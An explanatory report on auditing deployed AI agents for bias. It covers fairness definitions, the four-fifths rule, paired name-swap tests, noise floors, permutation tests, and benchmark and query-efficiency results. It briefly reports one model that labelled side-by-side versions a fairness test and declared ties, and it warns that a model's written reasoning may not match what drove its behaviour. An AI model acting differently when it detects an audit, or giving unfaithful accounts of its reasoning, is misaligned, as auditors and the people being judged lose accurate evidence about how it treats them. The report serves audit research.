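# Bias and explainability in deployed AI agents: what audits can and cannot show

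## Agents, measures of fairness and what an audit needs to see

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions, such as running a search, opening a file, calling another program or making a decision. Most agents today consist of a large language model and a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let the model act. Organisations use agents to screen job applicants, recommend credit and triage patients, and individuals use them to shop or make bookings. People want to know whether these agents treat some groups worse than others, and whether anyone can find out why an agent made a particular decision. An audit is an organised attempt to answer those questions with evidence.

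Most of the concepts that auditors use predate agents and come from work on scoring tools, which take a fixed set of facts about a person and return a number or a yes or no. Such tools are common in hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of US employers that screen or rank applicants by algorithm at over 90%. The concepts also apply to agents, but they don't always fit well, because an agent does more than return a score.

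### The loop and the trajectory

A scoring tool computes $y = f(x)$, one output for one input. An agent runs a loop: it takes in its situation, chooses an action, receives a result, and chooses again in the light of that result until it stops. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write one full run, called a trajectory, as

$$\tau = \big((s_t, a_t, o_t)_{t=0}^{T-1},\ s_T\big)$$

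Here $s_t$ is the agent's state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it takes and $o_t$ is the observation it receives. A run is a sequence of these triples that starts at step 0 and ends in state $s_T$, and success or failure is a property of the whole sequence.

Suppose a recruiter asks an agent for five candidates for an accounting post. The starting state $s_0$ contains the recruiter's brief and the agent's standing instructions. The first action $a_0$ is a search of a candidate database, and the observation $o_0$ is a list of 200 profiles. The agent then opens 40 of the files, writes to a dozen people whose files lack a certificate, reads the replies and names five candidates. A candidate can lose out at any step in ways that the final list doesn't show. For example, the search words might match the way one group tends to write its CVs, or the agent might ask one applicant for proof of a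 qualification and take another's word for it.

Real hiring already follows a similar sequence of steps without a language model. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits Barcelona's public employment service, where a human analyst turns an employer's vacancy into search terms, runs them on a commercial platform called TalentClue, reviews the resulting profiles and sends the employer a shortlist. The audit divides this process into seven stages, from vacancy to handover. The recruiting agent in the example carries out the middle stages by itself.

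An execution trace is the stored log of a trajectory, which consists of the inputs, tool calls, tool results and outputs. It usually contains less than the full trajectory because ordinary logs record text but not the model's internal activations.

### Whom an agent can treat unequally

An agent can be unfair to the person it judges, such as a job candidate or a borrower. It can also be unfair to the person it serves. If two recruiters gave it the same brief, it could search longer for one of them because of how that recruiter's name or English reads. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, raise this kind of case for online advertising when they ask whether a man and a woman who are equally interested in a product are equally likely to see the advertisement for it. An agent can also be unfair to third parties whose income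 depends on its choices, such as a seller whose goods a shopping agent never displays or a small job board that a recruiting agent never searches.

Researchers designed most measures of fairness for people who are being judged. To apply them to users or sellers, an auditor must first decide which outcome counts as favourable, such as a thorough answer, a low price or a place in the results.

It also matters whether a harm is allocative or representational. Allocative harm means that someone goes without a job, a loan or a treatment. Representational harm means that a system depicts a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, whether or not anyone loses a concrete benefit. The recruiting agent causes representational harm if its notes describe women as "supportive" and men as "decisive" when their files are similar. Since the agent reads its own notes when it draws up the shortlist, this wording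 can later keep someone from getting the job. The measures that follow deal with allocation.

### Five definitions of fairness

Let $G$ be a person's group, $D$ the decision (1 if the person is shortlisted), $Y$ what the decision is meant to predict (1 if the person would do the job well), and $R$ a score that estimates the chance that $Y = 1$.

**Demographic parity**, also called statistical parity, asks for equal selection rates:

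$$P(D=1 \mid G=1) = P(D=1 \mid G=2)$$

Statistical parity does not depend on $Y$, so an auditor can check it without knowing who was qualified. Critics usually object that it ignores $Y$. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

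**Equalised odds**, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced, compares like with like:

$$P(D=1 \mid G=1, Y=y) = P(D=1 \mid G=2, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same false negative rate (the share of qualified people turned away) and the same false positive rate (the share of unqualified people selected). A perfect predictor always meets this requirement, but it can fail demographic parity.

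**Calibration** concerns what a score means:

$$P(Y=1 \mid R=r, G=1) = P(Y=1 \mid R=r, G=2) = r$$

Four in five candidates with a score of 0.8 should turn out well, whichever group they come from. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that if the same score meant different chances of success in the two groups, anyone reading the scores would have an incentive to treat the groups differently.

**Individual fairness** drops groups and compares people. In its standard form, from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, similar people must receive similar chances. With $M(x)$ for the probability that the agent shortlists someone with file $x$,

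$$|M(x) - M(x')| \le d(x, x')$$

where $d$ measures how far two candidates differ in ways that matter for the job. Everything hangs on $d$, and no formula supplies it. Somebody has to say whether a two-year career gap makes two accountants different.

**Counterfactual fairness** replaces that judgement with a causal model. Kusner and colleagues, who proposed it in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), ask whether the decision would have been the same had this very person belonged to another group. In the notation used here, the condition as the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) states it is

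$$P(D_{G \leftarrow g}(U)=d \mid X=x, G=g) = P(D_{G \leftarrow g'}(U)=d \mid X=x, G=g)$$

$X$ stands for the rest of the person's file and $U$ for background factors that group membership does not influence. The arrow means "set the group to this value and let the consequences follow". Those consequences can include a different school, postcode or job history, if the causal model includes them as effects of group membership. Applying the definition therefore takes more than changing the name on an otherwise identical CV. It also requires a causal model, which people may dispute. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that someone must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider, and how close each is to the actual one.

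*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) makes a different criticism, that the two measures are basically the same. A simple argument for this is that if a decision depends only on factors that group membership does not affect, and those factors have the same distribution in both groups, the selection rates are equal, as demographic parity requires.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

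In US employment practice, the impact ratio serves as a measure of demographic parity. It is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Four federal agencies adopted a threshold for it in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's regulations (EEOC, 2024), the agencies will generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap may also count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers.

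Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, show why the four-fifths rule needs qualification when samples are small. Two firms each select 30% of men and 20% of women, so each has an impact ratio of 0.20/0.30, or 0.67, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8. The first firm has 100 applicants of each sex, while the second has ten of each and hires three men and two women. If the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, men would have fallen below the threshold instead.

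A significance test asks how easily chance alone could produce a gap of the observed size. Bommasani and colleagues use the common pooled test, with selection rates $s_1$ and $s_2$, group sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, and $\hat p$ for the selection rate of everyone together:

$$z = \frac{|s_1 - s_2|}{\sqrt{\hat p (1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

A $z$ of 1.96 or more means that chance would produce a gap this large less than about 5% of the time. For the firm with ten applicants of each sex, $z$ is 0.52. For the larger firm, $\hat p$ is 0.25 and $z$ is 0.10/0.061, or 1.63, so even there the gap falls short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. The same two rates would reach it with about 145 applicants of each sex.

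Without a significance test, the impact ratio is often misleading. If two groups of ten have the same 25% chance of selection, the ratio will still fall below 0.8 nearly four times in five. With 100 in each group, it does so roughly a third of the time. In large groups, the ratio can miss a real difference. Selection rates of 50% and 45% among 5,000 applicants each give a ratio of 0.9, which is above the 0.8 threshold, but a $z$ of 5, which is far beyond what chance explains. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, an early statistical study, found that both kinds of error were common.

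Agents add another difficulty because they select in stages. Suppose women are 90% as likely as men to appear in the recruiting agent's search results, 90% as likely to have their files opened once they appear, and 90% as likely to reach the shortlist once the agent has read their files. Each stage meets the threshold, but the whole process has a ratio of $0.9^3$, about 0.73, which falls below it. The guidelines start from this overall figure, the "bottom line", and if it shows no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually examine the individual stages. They could therefore miss a search step that disfavours women if the reading step favours women enough to offset it.

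Pooling results across different jobs can also hide bias. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but recommends equal numbers of men and women overall.

The four-fifths rule was never the legal definition of discrimination. Raghavan and Kim show that US courts treated it as a rule of thumb and generally preferred significance tests. It has now lost its official standing. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing the rule embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination. On 9 December SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported that the commission had approved a final rule withdrawing them. The law firm Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) had argued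 beforehand that liability for disparate impact would outlast the guidelines. People will probably keep using 0.8 out of habit. Galdón-Clavell used it as a benchmark in Barcelona while noting that neither EU nor Spanish law contains such a figure.

### Why the criteria conflict

In general, an agent cannot satisfy all of these definitions at once, however good it is, and an example with small numbers can show this.

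For example, an agent might screen two groups of 100 candidates. In group 1, 50 are qualified, and in group 2, 35 are, so the groups' base rates are 50% and 35%. The agent gives every candidate a score of either 80% or 20% and shortlists those with 80%. The scores are calibrated, meaning that in both groups 80% of the high scorers and 20% of the low scorers are qualified. For that to hold, group 1 must have 50 high scorers and group 2 must have 25.

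| | Group 1 | Group 2, calibrated scores | Group 2, error rates matched to group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| Shortlisted | 50 | 25 | 41 |
| Qualified among those shortlisted | 40 (80%) | 20 (80%) | 28 (68%) |
| Qualified candidates who reach the shortlist | 80% | 57% | 80% |
| Unqualified candidates who reach the shortlist | 20% | 8% | 20% |
| Impact ratio | | 0.50 | 0.82 |

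With calibrated scores, a qualified member of group 2 has a 57% chance of selection, compared with 80% for a qualified member of group 1. The last column shows the results if the error rates were equal instead. In that case, only 68% of group 2's shortlisted members are qualified, so a place on the shortlist is weaker evidence of being qualified in group 2 than in group 1. The calibrated agent fails the four-fifths rule, while the agent with equal error rates passes it. Neither agent satisfies demographic parity in the strict sense.

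Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no cleverness gets round this. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, $x$ the average score of its qualified members and $y$ the average score of its unqualified ones. Calibration forces the group's average score to equal its base rate, so $px + (1-p)y = p$, which rearranges to

$$y = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-x)$$

This version of fairness in errors requires $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups. The equation can then hold for both groups only if their base rates $p$ are equal or prediction is perfect ($x = 1$ and $y = 0$). A second theorem shows that a system that nearly meets all the conditions must predict almost perfectly or face nearly equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human recruiters as much as to agents.

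Chouldechova reached a companion result for yes-or-no decisions. If PPV is the share of positive decisions that prove correct, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

Hold PPV equal across groups with different $p$, and at least one of the error rates has to differ.

Her example was COMPAS, a scoring tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high risk. Northpointe, the vendor, answered that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were right about the data. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those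 rates and equal PPV and FNR, the equation gives a false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the white rate. This does not settle whether the tool was fair, because the recorded rates use new arrests as a proxy for new crimes, and unequal policing could produce part of the difference.

An auditor therefore has to choose a criterion and defend the choice, though in practice the choice often depends on which data are available. Equalised odds and calibration both require $Y$, and an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Barcelona's employment service does not systematically collect outcomes even for the people it shortlists, so an auditor there can compare selection rates but cannot calculate error rates.

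### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Measuring a gap does not show how it arose, and the terms for discussing its cause are easy to confuse. Transparency concerns what outsiders can learn about an agent: whether it took part in a decision, which model it runs on, and what data and instructions it had. Interpretability concerns whether a person can follow how the mechanism itself gets from input to output. A person can do this with a short decision tree, but not with the billions of numerical weights in a language model. A vendor could publish every one of those weights, and so be highly transparent, without making the model interpretable.

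A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision that someone produces afterwards without changing the system. It may be a set of scores for the inputs (feature attribution), a reconstruction from logs, or the model's own statement of its reasons. Such an account can be clear but wrong. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it correctly describes what produced the behaviour.

An explanation of a scoring tool has to account for one output. Chaduvula and colleagues point out that with an agent, people also want to know why it picked a tool, abandoned a strategy or failed to recover from a mistake. In the hiring example, a rejected candidate might need to know why the agent never opened her file. She cannot learn this from a list of the features that mattered in the final ranking, because the agent never ranked her.

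### Levels of access

How far an auditor can investigate bias or explainability depends on the access given by the vendor, who builds the system, and the deployer, who uses it on people.

An auditor with black-box access can submit inputs and see outputs. This is enough to compare the results for two CVs that differ only in a name. The auditor cannot see who the real applicants are or, when the system is an agent, the steps it takes between receiving the brief and producing the shortlist.

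Execution traces record those steps, so an auditor can see which search terms the agent used, whose files it opened and whom it asked for further proof, and can compute a selection rate at each point. Traces may also contain the model's written reasoning, but Chaduvula and colleagues caution that this reasoning is self-reported and can differ from what drove the behaviour.

With white-box access to a model's weights and internal activations, a researcher can look for a representation of a candidate's sex, even when the CV never mentions it, and alter that representation to see whether the decision changes. Deployers often cannot grant this access because they do not have it themselves. TalentClue, for example, withheld its matching logic, its weighting of signals and any internal fairness results from both Barcelona's employment service and the auditors.

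Even full access to the model cannot replace the deployer's own records, which show who applied, who got through and sometimes what happened next. Galdón-Clavell cites an argument by Casper and colleagues that rigorous audits need both white-box access and this "outside-the-box" material on development, deployment and organisational context.

Each source of evidence leaves something out. Bommasani and colleagues note that one employer's records cannot show whether rejection there predicts rejection elsewhere. Researchers who send fictitious applications to real employers cannot observe the process behind the replies, and those who test a tool outside the setting where it is used cannot observe its outcomes there.

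Records are also incomplete. In the data that Bommasani and colleagues obtained from a vendor of game-based hiring tests, 40.2% of applicants had reported their race. In Barcelona, 24% of entries had no gender recorded, and the employment service kept no record of the candidates whom the platform's search left out. Nobody can compute an impact ratio for that search, because the number of eligible candidates in each group is unknown.

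## Paired tests and how to tell bias from noise

An auditor with only black-box access can still run an experiment called a paired test. She writes one case, makes copies that differ only in a cue to the person's group, and compares the decisions. Economists have long used this design to study human employers. In a well-known 2004 field experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs under names such as Emily and Lakisha.

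A language model can give the same CV 72 points on one call and 77 on the next. If a CV gets 77 with the name Emily and 72 with the name Lakisha, the auditor cannot tell whether the name made any difference until she knows how much the scores vary when the CV stays the same.

### Running the test

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, applied the method to hiring, lending and medical triage, and their procedure shows the usual steps.

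The test starts with 48 neutral profiles. Each gives 40 to 75 words of facts relevant to the decision, such as experience or debt, and leaves out names, pronouns, age, location and any revealing employer. Twenty of the profiles are borderline, because a small nudge can only change a decision that was already close.

Next they made a matched set of six versions of each profile, changing only the name to signal each combination of race or ethnicity (white, Black or Hispanic) and gender (male or female). They used five names for each group so that the result would not depend on any single name.

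Some auditors have a language model write the variants, which is riskier. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) generates the neutral candidate in one phase and adds the group cues in another. It warns that the model could still add stereotyped details in the second phase, and suggests that a person check a sample. If the versions differ in substance, the test mixes those differences with the effect of the group cues. This happened in one arm of *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), where the two racial groups had different applications. Separating race from application shrank the apparent gap from 0.32 to 0.01.

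The auditor then submits each version in a separate call, so that the model never sees them together. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* reports that one model, when shown the versions together without disguise, labelled every such set a fairness test and declared a tie whenever the contents were identical. Such a tie doesn't show how the model would treat applicants one at a time. The paper also cautions that an audit's findings apply only to the interface and wording it used.

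Finally, the auditor submits every version again, unchanged, at least once. Morla and colleagues describe the resulting scores with a simple model. For profile $i$, group $g$ and run $r$,

$$S_{i,g,r} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_g + \varepsilon_{i,g,r}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ reflects how strong the profile is, $\beta_g$ is the effect of the group cue, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that changes from call to call. The auditor wants to know whether the $\beta_g$ differ. All six versions in a set share $\alpha_i$, so comparing them with each other removes it. The auditor can estimate how large $\varepsilon$ is from the repeated calls.

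Two summaries are common. The flip rate is the share of the $n$ profiles for which the decision $D$ differs between two groups:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[D_{i,g} \neq D_{i,g'}\right]$$

The mean score range is the gap between the highest and lowest score in each matched set, averaged over the sets:

$$\text{mean range} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\max_g S_{i,g} - \min_g S_{i,g}\right)$$

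Noise inflates both of them.

### How much identical calls differ

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured the effect on a clinical agent that makes five model calls per patient. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times with identical wording. Across six yes-or-no decisions, two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Five other models had overall rates between 2.5% and 23.7%, and neither size nor vendor predicted which models would be noisy.

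Most of the noise came from a few close cases. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, all ten runs gave the same result. This makes it harder for auditors to tell bias from noise, because a group cue is also most likely to change the decision in close cases.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces noise but doesn't always eliminate it. It eliminated disagreement between runs in three of four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a model they reached through a commercial service still gave inconsistent answers in 22 of 960 comparisons. Taking a majority vote over five runs removed 39% of the main model's noise, but an auditor who does this is testing a voting system that the deployer may not use. Auditors should therefore measure noise on the system under audit, with the settings its deployer uses.

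### Reading a flip rate

Suppose a model advances a certain candidate with probability $p$ on each call. Two identical calls then disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is the noise floor for the flip rate. If a different name changes the probability to $q$, the chance that the two versions get different decisions is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\big] + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right is the average noise floor of the two versions. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that the effect of the name enters only as a square. A name that lowers a candidate's chance from 60% to 50% is a serious disadvantage, but the expected flip rate is 50% against an average floor of 49%, a difference too small for an audit of ordinary size to detect.

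The problem is worse if the auditor measures noise for only one of the groups. Suppose the reference group has a 60% chance, which gives a noise floor of 48%, and the other group has a 70% chance. The expected flip rate is then 46%, which is below the floor even though the name affects the outcome. A flip rate at or below the noise floor is therefore not evidence of fairness.

The direction of the flips is more informative. If names have no effect, a flip is as likely to favour one group as the other. When 40 profiles flip and 30 of the flips favour the same group, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.2% of the time. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which needs only one call per version. It can miss bias that favours one group for some jobs and the other group for others.

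### Comparing six groups with two runs

With more than two groups, the range of scores can make noise look like bias. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an early draft, where they compared the range across six groups with the difference between two identical runs. The range was about 2.4 times as large, and they read this as substantial disparity. Almost all of the apparent disparity arose because the range of six noisy scores is usually larger than the difference between two, even when there is no bias.

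For example, when two fair dice are rolled, they differ by 1.9 points on average, but the highest and lowest of six fair dice differ by 4.1. The gap is larger because more throws give more chances of an extreme result, even though all the dice are equally fair.

For $k$ independent scores from the same distribution $F$, the expected range is

$$E[R_k] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[1 - F(x)^k - (1-F(x))^k\right]dx$$

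If the noise follows a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gap between the highest and lowest scores is $1.128\sigma$ for two scores and $2.534\sigma$ for six. With a standard deviation of 4 points, two identical runs differ by 4.5 points on average, and six versions of a profile span 10.1 points on average, even without bias. The ratio of the second gap to the first is 2.25. It would be 1.5 with three versions and 2.73 with ten.

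Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem if the auditor counts how often the six versions don't all get the same decision. If the model advances a candidate on 10% of calls regardless of name, two calls will disagree 18% of the time, while six calls will include at least one disagreement 47% of the time.

### Two ways to correct for noise

One remedy is to compare the range across the six groups with a noise floor that is also based on six scores. Morla and colleagues calculated this floor from their repeated calls. Their program measures how far each score lies from the average of its repeats, draws six of these deviations at random, scales them to the noise of the profile in question and takes their range. Repeating this many times gives the range to expect from noise alone.

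This correction can change the conclusion. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku scored job candidates directly, its scores for the six versions of a profile spanned 11.6 points out of 100 on average. This large spread was still within the matched noise floor of about 11.8. Across 40 sets of results, the mismatched comparison put 32 above the noise floor and the matched one put 10 above it. Most of those 10 came from a model whose scores hardly vary, which makes its floor close to zero and the ratio of spread to floor meaningless. In one case the ratio was 17, with a confidence interval from 5 to 56.

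The other remedy is a permutation test, which doesn't assume that the noise follows a normal curve. If names have no effect, the six scores in a matched set could have gone to the six names in any order. The auditor therefore shuffles the group labels within each set thousands of times and checks how often the shuffled data are at least as unequal as the real data.

She does have to choose the right measure of inequality, and the mean score range won't work. An invented example with three groups and two candidates shows the reason:

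| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 70 | 74 | 78 | 8 |
| Candidate 2 | 50 | 54 | 58 | 8 |
| Average | 60 | 64 | 68 | 8 |
| Candidate 2 after shuffling | 58 | 50 | 54 | 8 |
| New average | 64 | 62 | 66 | 4 |

Shuffling moves a candidate's scores between groups but leaves the highest and lowest scores as they were. The mean range over the two candidates is 8 before and after, so every shuffle ties with the real data and the test can never find anything. The range of the group averages does change, from 8 to 4, because the groups no longer come in the same order for both candidates. Morla and colleagues used this second quantity. With $T$ for its real value and $T_b$ for its value after shuffle $b$, the p-value from $B$ shuffles is

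$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{1 + B}$$

In the example, the groups would fall in the same order for both candidates one time in six by chance, so two candidates are too few to show bias. The probability that five candidates would all show the same order by chance is 1 in 1,296.

The matched floor shows whether a profile's scores vary more than noise alone would explain. The permutation test shows whether the same groups consistently score higher, which can happen even when their advantage is much smaller than the noise.

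### What AgentFairBench found

Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from four models: Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In hiring, a model decided whether to advance a candidate and gave a score out of 100. In lending, it approved or refused a loan and chose one of five interest-rate tiers. In triage, it decided whether to escalate a case and rated the urgency from 1 to 5. The researchers also varied the instructions, telling the model to decide directly, reason step by step, act out a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or say whether it would ask for more information. A fifth version added text about as long as the step-by-step instruction but didn't ask for reasoning.

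Each combination of model, domain and instruction makes one cell, and the study tested 34. Haiku and Llama covered all three domains, while Sonnet and Fable did only hiring, under two of the instructions. With 34 tests at the 5% level, one or two would be significant by luck, so the researchers applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results. Four cells passed the permutation test after this correction, all in hiring:

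| Model and instruction | Adjusted p-value | Mean score range, in points | Range divided by matched floor | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, direct | 0.003 | 5.6 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Llama, direct | 0.005 | 2.0 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Fable, debate | 0.011 | 4.2 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Sonnet, debate | 0.042 | 5.1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

None of these four cells had a range above its noise floor. Two other cells, both with Llama, had ranges clearly above theirs, but the permutation test showed no consistent order among the groups in either cell. If an auditor had used only one of the methods, the cells they flagged would have depended on which one they chose.

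The group effects were small. Their standard deviation was 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the noise, and the best-treated and worst-treated groups were 1.4 to 2.7 points apart on the 100-point scale.

In all four cells, white men's names received the lowest average score, the reverse of what experiments like Bertrand and Mullainathan's set out to detect. This result deserves some caution because the permutation test shows that the groups differ but doesn't identify which group is the exception. Two more cells, both with Haiku, narrowly missed significance. White men scored lowest in one and Black men in the other, which had the largest gap in the study, at 4.5 points.

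The researchers checked the direction on a second batch of 12 hiring profiles, and white men's names again came last overall. They put the probability of this happening by chance in both batches at 0.028, or 1 in 36. That figure is correct if they chose to test white men before seeing any results. If they chose the group after seeing the first batch, the second would match by chance one time in six, which is much weaker support.

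Only one of the 34 cells had an impact ratio below 0.8. In that cell, Sonnet was given direct instructions and advanced 50.0% of applications under white men's names and 64.6% under Black women's, a ratio of 0.774. The cell contains 24 profiles with two calls each, so the difference is between 24 and 31 favourable decisions out of 48.

The study found no significant group differences in lending or triage, or in how often a model asked for more information. Disparities did not grow steadily as the instructions called for more deliberation. The triage results are weaker evidence than the others because the clinician who reviewed the profiles objected to the yes-or-no decision, since triage ranks patients by priority and doesn't reject them.

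Every decision in AgentFairBench comes from a single model call. The debate takes place inside one reply, and no tool runs when a model requests more information. The results therefore concern the judgement at one step of a trajectory, and cannot show whether an agent would search differently for different people. The 24 hiring profiles are also invented and hand-picked, so the selection rates don't estimate any real employer's.

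### Statistical power

How much reassurance the 30 cells without a significant result provide depends on the test's power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists.

Morla and colleagues used simulation to estimate power when one group's scores shift and the other five groups' scores do not. They expressed the shift $d$ in standard deviations of the noise, so if that standard deviation is 4 points, $d = 0.5$ means a shift of 2 points.

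| Profiles | Calls per version | Power at $d = 0.8$ | Power at $d = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 77% | 33% |
| 24 | 2 | 98% | 66% |
| 12 | 3 | 92% | 48% |

The hiring test would almost certainly catch a large shift but would miss a moderate one a third of the time. The lending and triage tests, with 12 profiles, would miss a moderate shift about half the time or more. The effects the study found are roughly this size. When one group in six shifts by 0.5, the standard deviation across the six groups is about 0.2, which is within the range reported for the four significant cells. Similar effects could easily be present in some of the other 30 cells, so a null result here is good evidence against a large bias but only weak evidence of fairness.

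To detect a moderate shift with 97% power, an auditor needs about 50 profiles with two calls per version, or 36 with three. That comes to 100 or 108 calls per group for each instruction.

Scoring the same profiles more times cannot fully replace testing more profiles. An auditor who submits 24 profiles a hundred times each has 2,400 scores per group but still has only 24 cases, and a quirk in one of them will turn up a hundred times. Treating the repeats as separate cases makes chance differences look significant. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which drew on about two billion data points, avoids this by averaging all the results for each tested name or other entity before running significance tests.

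An audit can also state the smallest effect it could detect, so that readers can judge a null result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports this figure alongside its estimates and noise floor. The paper also compares the versions of each case under the same sampling seed, the number that determines a model's random choices.

### Getting more from each query

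A full run of AgentFairBench takes 1,080 calls and costs about $2.20 with Haiku, so an auditor testing short decisions can afford to run more queries to increase statistical power. The number of queries matters more when a vendor limits access or when each test is a long agent run.

More queries also tend to help an auditor more than access to the model's internals, at least for measuring a gap. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and had a second network estimate each one's demographic parity gap from 4 to 100 queries. With a reasonably large estimating network, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense, since the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs. The researchers also simulated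 a developer who secretly returns the answer to a different input. The auditor needed more detailed output or internal access to detect this, so a black-box test that sees only yes-or-no answers relies on the vendor to answer honestly, however many queries it uses.

Random sampling is a slow way to gain precision, because halving the error takes four times as many queries. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, try to do better by choosing each query in the light of earlier answers. Their method, BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), starts with a small sample and then repeats the following steps:

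1. It trains small language models to imitate the answers received so far. Many different imitations fit those answers about equally well.
2. Among them, it looks for the one with the largest gap between groups and the one with the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two values.
3. It finds the cases on which these two imitations disagree most and submits those to the real system.
4. The new answers rule out some of the imitations and so narrow the interval. The audit stops once the interval is narrow enough.

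The gap in question is a difference in ranking accuracy, meaning how often the system ranks a true positive above a true negative in each group. Hartmann and colleagues compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws at random within each group:

| System under audit | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-comment classifier with planted bias | 0.02 | 144 queries | 5,956 queries |
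| Toxic-comment classifier with planted bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1 mini inferring occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1 mini inferring occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

BAFA's largest saving in queries, 41-fold, was on a classifier that the researchers had deliberately made very biased. For GPT-4.1 mini, the commercial model, the saving was about fivefold at the strict target and small at the loose one. The loose target is of little use for that model because the real gap was only 0.02 to 0.045, and an error of 0.05 could hide it completely. BAFA was also less accurate than simple sampling for about the first 100 queries to GPT-4.1 mini.

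BAFA uses fewer queries but more computing, since it retrains its imitations in every round. It also needs a large pool of real texts with known correct answers and group labels. Hartmann and colleagues tested it on classifiers, so the reduction in queries doesn't carry over directly to matched sets or to agents that take many steps.

### Pooling evidence among auditors

Auditors can also save queries by sharing them. If one auditor checks a lender for sex bias and another checks it for age bias, each can reuse the other's answers, because every application includes both sex and age. de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration*, simulated this with three standard datasets of tabular records, using the recorded outcomes in place of a model's answers. Sharing between two auditors reduced the average error by 17.4% to 24.6%. Doubling a random sample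 would reduce it by about 29%, so sharing gave most of the benefit of doubling each auditor's queries.

More elaborate cooperation can make audits worse. Five auditors, each checking one yes-or-no attribute, could divide the population into 32 combinations and agree to query all of them equally. Many of those combinations are rare, so this leaves too few queries for the common ones. In the simulations, planning queries this way stopped helping, and sometimes did harm, once all five auditors took part, but sharing the answers afterwards still helped.

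Hospitals and employers often cannot share their queries, because these contain personal records. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, have each auditor share only four counts: the number of queries about group A, the number of those with a positive decision, and the same two figures for group B. With $A_j$, $a_j$, $B_j$ and $b_j$ for auditor $j$'s counts, the joint estimate of the demographic parity gap is

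$$\frac{\sum_j a_j}{\sum_j A_j} - \frac{\sum_j b_j}{\sum_j B_j}$$

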